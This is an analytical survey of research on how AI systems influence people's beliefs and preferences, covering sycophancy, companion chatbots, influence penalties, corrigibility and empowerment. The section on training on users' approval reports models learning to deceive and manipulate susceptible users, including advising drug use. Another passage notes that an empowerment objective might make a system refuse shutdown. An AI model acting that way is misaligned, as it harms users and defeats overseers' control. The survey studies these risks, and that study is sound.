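Influence can also be bad when it is perfectly mutual. As a boy, Augustine stole some pears with a group of friends. He didn't want the pears, knew the theft was wrong, and later insisted that he would never have done it alone. He wrote that once someone says "come on, let's do it," everyone is ashamed not to be shameless. If the boys were all equally susceptible, each influenced the others as much as they influenced him.

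Such boys can still be real friends on the view of Cocking and Kennett (2000), who argue in *Friendship and Moral Danger* that a relationship which leads someone morally astray can be a friendship and can be valuable in its own right. *What's bad about friendship with bad people* notes that various philosophers side with Aristotle instead, and hold that the best friendships require virtue or that bad people cannot be good friends. If Cocking and Kennett are right, even a definition that perfectly identified friendship would not identify good influence.

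With AI systems, symmetry is also easy to fake. Suppose an assistant changes users' minds in 10% of conversations. It could announce that it had changed its own mind in a random 10% of conversations, whatever the user had said. Both sides would then have the same probability of updating, but the user would have no influence on the assistant. Comparing the two transfer entropies would reveal this. It would not necessarily reveal that an assistant makes real concessions but forgets them when the chat ends, while the user's new opinion lasts for years. The delay used to measure transfer entropy therefore has to be long enough to distinguish a concession from a lasting change of view, since users' effect on a chatbot can be strong but brief, as it was in the chat logs of people with delusions.

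A large imbalance might still be a useful warning. A mentor has a few pupils, who also have other teachers, whereas one assistant could push millions of people in the same direction.

### The friend who only agrees

In the last row of the table, the user appears to dominate the assistant. Sycophancy is an assistant's habit of agreeing with users when agreement isn't warranted. Like the music recommender, a perfectly sycophantic assistant only matches what the user already thinks, so I(A;Sk | S0) is zero and the assistant looks harmless.

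People can become more confident in a view without changing it. Suppose a woman is 70% sure that she was right in a quarrel with her sister. An honest friend would agree with her 80% of the time if she was right and 20% of the time if she was wrong. By Bayes' theorem, that friend's agreement should raise her confidence to 90%, and a second, independent friend's agreement should raise it to 97%. An assistant that agrees with everyone gives her no evidence, so she should stay at 70%, but if she mistakes it for an honest friend, she ends up at 90%. Even if the auditor records her exact confidence, I(A;Sk | S0) is still zero, as it was for the tailored campaign, and the influence appears only when the assistant is compared with another.

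A comparison may also miss the influence if the auditor records only which side people take. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each user gets a flattering or a neutral assistant, and a month later everyone still holds their original view. The mutual information between the toss and the view is zero. The auditor then shows everyone a strong argument for the other side. If 40% of the neutral assistant's users change their minds but only 10% of the flattering assistant's do, the mutual information rises to 0.09 bits.

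In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how flattery affects people's judgement of conflicts like the woman's, in two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants. In one study, people read a scenario and then an AI response that either affirmed the user's actions or agreed with the human consensus. In the other, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. The sycophantic model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Sycophancy made people less inclined towards prosocial behaviour, including repairing the relationship, and encouraged dependence on the AI. The difference on one outcome was about 62% with the written scenarios and 25% in the live conversations, so studies that use only imagined conflicts may overstate the effect.

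Part of the difference in this comparison could come from criticism rather than flattery, because a response that follows the human consensus will sometimes tell users they were wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, which presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Two of its studies add a third AI that questions users' views. The finding in its title is a different harm from hardened opinions, in that people who get used to constant agreement may start to find talking to their friends more effortful and less satisfying.

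Flattery might also make people surer of an answer without bringing them closer to the right one. Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that sycophantic AI made people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment designed to separate confidence from accuracy, in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with feedback from an AI system. The researchers predicted that sycophantic feedback would raise confidence more than feedback that challenged a wrong guess, even among people who never found the rule. They expected an unmodified chatbot to raise confidence too. This is a good design for detecting entrenchment because the task, unlike a family quarrel, has a correct answer to check.

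### Companion chatbots

Some companies sell chatbots as friends or partners. People commonly hope that these chatbots will relieve loneliness and fear that they will replace human company. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that using a companion chatbot for three weeks had no significant effect on loneliness, social health, or participants' interactions and relationships with other people. Participants spent at least ten minutes a day with the chatbot or, in the control group, playing word games. Both groups kept this up for an average of 6.6 days a week.

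The exception was the desire to connect socially, which was higher in the chatbot group on day 7 (an average of 1.95 against 1.46) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49). It's unclear whether this difference is good, because the conversations might have made people more sociable or reminded them of what they were missing. With five outcomes measured repeatedly, one could also differ by chance, although a similar gap on two dates makes that less likely. The null results don't rule out small effects, and three weeks is a short time for a friendship to develop.

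*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* explains why such studies need several outcomes. It measures loneliness separately from contact with family and friends, since a chatbot could make people feel less alone while they see fewer people. It rates emotional dependence from 1 to 5, with questions about how distressed people feel when separated from the chatbot and how much they think they need it. Many people would score highly if asked the same questions about a close friend, so a high score can show attachment, but someone still has to judge when attachment to a chatbot is a problem.

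### What users and assistants would need

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, propose minimum requirements for relationships between users and AI assistants. They derive these from values that apply to relationships between people:

- **Benefit.** The burdens of the relationship should not consistently outweigh its benefits. Developers should test assistants for abusive output and bad advice, and monitor their effects on users over time.
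- **Flourishing.** Users should be able to develop into the people they want to be. An assistant that always agrees gives them no reason to question themselves.
- **Autonomy.** Developers should not deliberately create emotional dependence, for instance by having an assistant claim that it missed the user. They should also test for dependence that nobody intended.
- **Care.** If people come to rely on an assistant, its developer should take responsibility for their needs, including when it withdraws the service. After the company Luka removed features from its Replika companions in early 2023, some users felt that they had lost their best friend.

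The second and third requirements can conflict, because an assistant that supports a user's growth may have to challenge what the user currently wants. Manzini and colleagues leave open whether assistants should follow people's immediate preferences or their longer-term interests. They warn against paternalism and suggest that users and assistants make decisions together, as doctors and patients increasingly do. Shared decision-making works well for choosing a treatment, but it is harder when the conversation itself may be changing what the user thinks is in her interest.

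Today's assistants appear to lack some features that most accounts of friendship require. Friends care about each other, and Manzini and colleagues argue that if caring involves feeling concern, an assistant can only simulate it. They assume for their analysis that the assistant experiences nothing, and so cannot benefit from the relationship or flourish in it. On the same assumption, it has no interests of its own for a user to share, as Iris's friend shares hers. A companion that always adapts to its user also removes the friction of dealing with someone who has their own opinions and demands.

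Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems could be conscious, and Manzini and colleagues take no position. They also cite a debate over whether a person and a robot could have the reciprocity, equality and mutual empathy that Aristotle's account of friendship is often taken to require. But not every valuable relationship has all these features. Parents care for small children who cannot care for them in the same way, and some people may want an assistant's company because it isn't human.

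The lack of consequences for the assistant may matter most for its influence. A friend who gives selfish advice risks the other person's anger and perhaps the friendship. Manzini and colleagues point out that disappointment, anger and loss of trust cannot hurt an assistant that has no emotions. The developer can lose a customer, but that risk gives it a reason to keep users pleased, and flattery may do this better than honest advice.

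## Using the measure to limit or reward a system

If commercial pressure favours flattery, a developer who wants an assistant to behave differently has to change what training rewards. One way is to subtract a penalty for influence from the reward. Training then favours whatever behaviour reduces the penalty, which may not be what the developer intended.

### Penalties for influence

The assistant in the earlier example chooses between a message that always persuades and one that leaves users evenly split. Suppose its reward is the share of users who end up in favour, minus one point for each bit of influence. The table compares two ways of measuring that influence, with an even split as the baseline.

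| Share of users who get the persuading message | Reward without a penalty | Reward minus mutual information | Reward minus divergence from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Under a penalty on mutual information, the assistant does best by persuading everyone. Increasing the penalty doesn't change this, because an action that never varies has no mutual information with anything. The penalty also discourages variety, so a tutor who answers each pupil's own question receives a larger penalty than a broadcaster who sends everyone the same propaganda. Conditioning on people's earlier views doesn't help, since the campaign that tailored its pitch to each type of voter also scored zero.

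A penalty on channel capacity would close this loophole, because capacity doesn't fall when the system repeats itself. But it would also penalise an assistant for being able to tell a woman truthfully whether her train is cancelled, since that answer can share up to one bit of information with her belief.

A penalty on divergence from the baseline works better, but it reduces persuasion without eliminating it. In the example, with a penalty of one point per bit, the assistant scores highest by sending the persuading message to a third of users, which leaves two thirds in favour. With a penalty of five points per bit, about 53% end up in favour.

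In 2022 Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed how a developer might apply a baseline penalty to a recommender before releasing it. They trained a model on records of past use to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then defined "safe shifts", such as the changes that would happen without the system's interference, and penalised the recommender for moving users away from these. In simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged. However, researchers can check the true preferences of simulated users, which a company can't do with its customers.

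Kanwal and Tran propose hard limits instead of a penalty. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at step t, π the system's policy and π₀ a baseline policy. The influence at step t is the distance d between the preferences expected under each:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

The system must then satisfy two conditions:

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t

B is a budget for the whole period, and Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change. The baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be a human tutor.

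The formulas don't quite do what Kanwal and Tran want. Δ(t) is the gap between the person and the baseline at step t, not the change since the previous step, so the second condition limits how far someone moves but not how fast. The budget counts a lasting change again at every step. With weekly steps, a one-point shift that lasts a year uses 52 points of the budget, while a 20-point shift that disappears after two weeks uses only 40. The distance is between expected preferences, so it can miss polarisation, as comparing averages did for the readers whose ratings split between 0 and 100.

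The first two problems are easy to fix, for example by limiting how much the gap changes from one step to the next. Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing against no intervention isn't enough when people's preferences are already on a harmful course, as with addiction or violence. Under such a limit, a successful treatment for addiction would count as excessive influence.

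### Comparing a person's values with those under an inactive system

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose that an AI model's overriding objective should be to empower particular people to guide, correct and control it. In 2024 Max Harms had sketched a formula for such an objective:

score = empowerment × similarity

Empowerment here is how much the system increases a person's power compared with doing nothing. Similarity compares the probabilities of the values the person might hold with what those probabilities would be if the system did nothing. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. One version is e⁻ᴰ, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in nats.

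Suppose a man has a 10% chance of coming to care about animal welfare if his assistant does nothing, and a 50% chance if they discuss moral philosophy. The similarity is then 0.6, so under the formula the discussion is worthwhile only if it raises the assistant's contribution to the man's power by at least two thirds. Harms admits that his formula discourages a system from helping people change in ways they would approve of, even by talking about the history of philosophy. He offers it as a stopgap because he doesn't know a better formula.

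Steven Byrnes, who doubts that manipulation has a useful definition, thinks the stopgap is worse than Harms admits, because even a plain fact can change what someone wants. Harms replied that he means only final values, so the system could still tell him that a shop was closed, since that would change only his plans. But he worries about a system that warps his values by telling him a series of facts. His reply works less well for the woman who gave up meat after learning about farms than for the man whose bakery was closed.

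The formula also discourages a system from protecting people against manipulation by others. Suppose a cult will recruit a woman unless her assistant warns her. She would come to believe in the cult if the assistant were inactive, so a warning moves her values away from that baseline and lowers the score. If the assistant had already helped her move to a town that the cult's recruiters never visit, it would have a reason to convert her itself, because that would bring her values back to the baseline.

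Harms accepts this criticism and suggests comparing the person only with how they would be if the system froze for a moment. The woman's values hardly change in a minute, so the assistant could warn her without penalty. But a baseline that keeps resetting penalizes gradual influence very little. Moving the probability that someone holds a view from 50% to 90% in one step gives a divergence of 0.53 bits, while 40 steps of one percentage point, each compared with the step before, total only 0.016 bits. A fixed baseline prevents this but brings back the problem with the cult.

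### When preferences are part of the problem

Engineers often describe a task for an AI system as a Markov decision process. This consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores the results. The reward function never changes. Carroll et al. introduce a version called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, in which it can. They add a set Θ of cognitive states, θ, which include anything that affects how the person judges events, such as beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world:

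T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Before any influence, Bob rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. If doing nothing scores zero and the system uses Bob's rating at each moment, showing him conspiracy theories three times scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he didn't want this at the start.

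The mathematics doesn't establish that the original Bob is right, though most people would side with him. The same numbers could describe a shy man whose assistant talks him into dance classes, which he dreads at first and then loves. Carroll et al. also point out that a different story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the formal structure.

A designer therefore has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll et al. compare eight answers and approximately match several of them to existing methods.

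| Whose judgement counts | Similar methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Recommenders trained for long-run engagement | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers | Rewards winning people over by any means |
| The person at the start | Learning someone's preferences once, then optimising for them | Can lock in early preferences |
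| The person as they would have become without the system | The 2022 work on safe shifts | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| The person at each moment, but only if the system leaves their preferences on their natural course | None; proposed by Carroll et al. | Often allows only inaction |
| The person now, ignoring all later steps | Recommenders that maximise the next click | Less capable, and can still reward influence |
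| One privileged version of the person, such as a fully informed one | Methods that correct for people's biases | Someone has to choose the version |
| Every version the person could become | None; proposed by Carroll et al. | Often allows only inaction |

The second row gives one possible explanation of sycophancy. When people rate an answer after reading it, anything that has won them over raises the rating, including flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information.

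A system that serves the person as they were at the start gains nothing by changing the standard used to judge it, but it can reinforce harmful beliefs. If a patient begins therapy believing that his unhealthy habits of thought are good for him, a chatbot that serves his initial preferences will encourage those habits. Learning his preferences again later may not help, because by then the chatbot may have entrenched them.

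A system that serves a person's early self can also change that person a great deal. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition gets him to become a poet and then keeps him working as one, however miserable he is.

Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a scheme that takes months, but it may choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon would avoid this. However, Carroll et al. prove for a simple class of cases that a system rewarded according to the person's opinion at each moment will permanently change that person if doing so raises the long-run average reward and the system's horizon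 is long enough.

### How an assistant can hold people back

A system can lock in preferences even if nobody wants it to. In a mathematical model, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, give each person an assistant that keeps an estimate, M, of the person's values, V. The assistant updates its estimate gradually, and its advice pulls the person towards that estimate:

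M(t+1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)]

E is the set of values that best suits current conditions, and w is how quickly people learn from experience. λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, and α is how strongly it influences the person. (The full model also includes friends and random exploration.)

If conditions change at a steady speed v, these equations imply that a person's values eventually lag behind by

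(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, the lag is v/w. With the assistant, it is five times as long when α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, but only 1.4 times as long if the assistant learns ten times faster (λ = 0.5). So the assistant can slow people down considerably just by relying on an outdated picture of them.

Users may not notice, because in the model people use an assistant more when its estimate is close to their own values, so they can keep trusting it while both fall behind. But the model assumes that each set of conditions has a best set of values. Someone who thinks current social norms are wrong might welcome the delay, and Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

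### Requiring every version of the person to agree

The last row of the table is an attempt to avoid taking sides. Carroll et al. call a policy π unambiguously desirable if every version of the person would judge it at least as good as the system doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward by the standards of θ, and π₀ is the inactive policy. The system then chooses a policy that passes, such that no other passing policy is better for at least one version and worse for none. A tutor could meet this requirement if every version of a pupil would be glad to read better.

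The problem is that any version of the person can reject a policy. The original Bob rejects conspiracy theories and the converted Bob wants them all the time, so the system can only do nothing. Inaction always passes because the test compares each policy with inaction, and in many settings it may be the only policy that passes.

The requirement may also become stricter as systems become more persuasive, because Θ contains every cognitive state that some policy of the system could produce. Suppose a smoker asks a chatbot to help her quit. If the chatbot could also make her proud of smoking, it can't help her quit if the proud smoker she might have become would object. A less persuasive chatbot could help her, because Θ would not include that version of her.

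Kanwal and Tran argue that alignment becomes trivial unless designers also say which changes in preferences count as improvements. Carroll et al. agree that such judgements are hard to avoid, and suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. Their analysis assumes that the designer knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how the system would change them. The problem is harder in practice because designers would have to estimate both.

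### Removing the incentive but not the effect

Another approach is to let the system affect people's preferences but give it no reward for doing so. In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed doing this with causal influence diagrams. The designer marks some part of the world as delicate, such as a user's preferences. Training then ignores any effect an action has on the reward through that part.

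Suppose a video app can show a user either clips or films for ten weeks. At first, her enjoyment is 5 out of 10 for clips and 6 for films. After one week of clips, her enjoyment of them rises to 9 and stays there. An app that maximises her actual enjoyment shows her clips, because they earn 5 + 9 × 9 = 86 points and films earn 60. If the designer instead scores each video by the tastes she would have had without the app, the app no longer gains anything by changing her taste. Clips then earn 50 points and films 60, so the app shows her films.

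But the app may change her taste anyway. If she had enjoyed clips at 7 from the start, they would earn 70 points by her natural tastes, so the app would show her clips for ten weeks. Her patience for films might fall just as far as under the original app. Without the incentive, the app no longer seeks the change, but it can still cause it as a side effect. A penalty discourages side effects, including good ones.

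Carroll et al. group this approach with others that judge events by how the person would have developed without the system. They point out that it can still reward influence. In the case of the poet, if he would always have kept his ambition without the system, the system has an incentive to make him a poet and ignore his later misery. The approach also requires predicting how someone's preferences would have developed without the system, which is hard for a person who has used such systems since childhood.

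### Training on users' approval

Training that rewards influence directly can teach a model to manipulate people. In experiments published in 2025, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy and booking travel. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. For example, one told a user recovering from addiction to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week.

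Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with almost everyone else. Additional safety training and using another model to filter the training data sometimes helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler. Another language model played the users, so the results show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often real people would reward it.

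A limit on average influence might not catch this behaviour, because a system can stay within the limit by concentrating its influence on a few people. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each user gets the manipulative model or a harmless one, and the manipulative model changes the minds of the susceptible 2% and nobody else. The mutual information between the toss and whether a user's mind changed is about 0.01 bits, a third of the value for the two articles. A limit for each user would be better, but to apply it the developer would have to know who was susceptible, which the models in these experiments had learned from the conversations.

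### Rewarding influence

Other researchers have added influence to the reward instead of subtracting it. In the apple-gathering game that Jaques and colleagues used, this led one agent to reveal where the apples were, but the agents also earned rewards from the game itself.

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) tested rewards for influence without any other task. They simulated two agents moving around a circle. Each could feel when it crossed the other agent, a fixed object or a "shadow" that followed the other agent at a distance, but could not feel its own shadow being crossed. One reward, for influence, was based on the mutual information between an agent's movements and what it felt when it then kept still. The other, for impressionability, was based on the mutual information between what an agent felt while still and how it moved next. With both rewards,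 the agents spent far more time interacting with each other than with objects or shadows. A reward for curiosity alone did not have this effect.

When the researchers removed the reward for impressionability, the agents kept interacting just as much, because they took turns influencing each other. In another experiment, one agent earned points whenever a second agent was in the correct half of the circle, but the second earned nothing for being there. With both mutual-information rewards, the first agent learned to use their interaction to "manipulate/guide" the second to the correct half. Removing the reward for impressionability made this harder.

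Fernando and colleagues conclude that impressionability is useful when one party has to learn from another. Their experiment also suggests why it is risky, because the first agent got all the points. A person who enjoys spending time with a companion chatbot might be in a similar position to the second agent if the business running the chatbot could use it to sell them things.

Rewarding an AI system for its mutual information with people's beliefs would be a bad idea even if all its messages were honest. The assistant with one persuasive message would get the most reward by sending it to 60% of users and withholding it from the rest, because the mutual information peaks at that rate. If the message were a true warning about a contaminated medicine, 40% of patients would not receive it.

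It seems safer to reward a system for being influenced by people. Some researchers have proposed training interfaces to maximise mutual information between a user's commands and what happens next, so that the system responds reliably to instructions. One critic objected that a response can be reliable without being what the user meant. For example, a user might enter 1 to turn on a light, but the system might always place a coin heads up for 1 and tails up for 0. The mutual information is then a full bit, but the light stays off. A defender replied that the proposal also rewards a link between the situation and the user's command, which makes the controls more intuitive.

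### Empowering the person

Empowerment generalizes a similar idea. It is the largest mutual information that a person could achieve between their actions and their later situation. If a woman can reliably get to any of eight places, she has 3 bits of empowerment over where she ends up. If an assistant that books travel lets her reach 64 places, she has 6 bits. The assistant can increase her empowerment without knowing where she wants to go, so this objective seems to avoid the problem of inferring her preferences.

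It doesn't prevent the assistant from changing her goals. If the assistant persuades her to want only what its sponsor sells, she can still reach 64 places, so her empowerment is still 6 bits. Empowerment depends on what she could do, not on what she wants or how she came to want it.

Harms tries to capture whether the world responds to a person's choices, not just whether they get what they want. In his example, a queen orders her meals from servants and chooses pizza, her favorite, 90% of the time. The score measures how much better her meals are than if her orders had reflected randomly chosen tastes, on a scale of value from −100 to 100.

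| How the servants behave | The queen's power over her meals |
|---|---|
| They bring what she orders 70% of the time | 31 |
| They always bring what she orders | 57 |
| They read her body language and bring her favourite food whatever she orders | 0 |

In the last case she always eats what she likes, but her orders have no effect. This would rule out a system that took over people's lives and gave them everything they wanted. But Harms's overall measure of power averages over all the values a person might have, with fixed weights, so it too does not depend on which values they actually hold. Harms acknowledges that a system maximising it would completely reshape people's values if this made them more powerful. He therefore multiplies empowerment by similarity, which brings back all the difficulties of using a baseline.

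One proponent of empowerment has argued that a powerful AI system will have to learn to protect its own goals from manipulation, and could apply what it learns to people. Byrnes doubts that this will work. A system whose goal is to make paperclips has a simple reason to keep that goal, since it would make fewer paperclips with a different one. People are still working out what they want, and they object to manipulation because it interferes with that process. The system would have no experience of anything similar.

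Kanwal and Tran would use empowerment mainly when a system is uncertain about what someone wants. The greater the uncertainty, the more the system should keep the person's options open. They say these options must include changing one's beliefs and preferences, as well as reaching different places. This requirement would count against an assistant that left the woman able to go anywhere but unable to question its sponsor. But a designer would have to measure how far the woman's own actions could change her preferences. Measuring how many preferences she could be led to adopt would give a very high score to someone who believes every advert.

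Designers must also decide how to weigh a person's present empowerment against their future empowerment. Harms considers adding up a person's empowerment at every moment, and finds that such a system might refuse to shut down when asked, because shutting down would deprive the person of an obedient assistant in the future. He would give much more weight to the present. The system would then obey, but it would have less incentive to protect the person from orders that could leave them powerless later.

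Harms advises against putting his formulas at the centre of training, and expects better results from a carefully chosen set of examples of good behaviour. A critic asked how anyone would choose the examples, since if they reflected a mixture of different ideas about manipulation, what the system learned might depend on luck. Harms would start with uncontroversial examples from a few familiar tasks and train the system to be passive everywhere else, then gradually relax these limits as researchers learned more.
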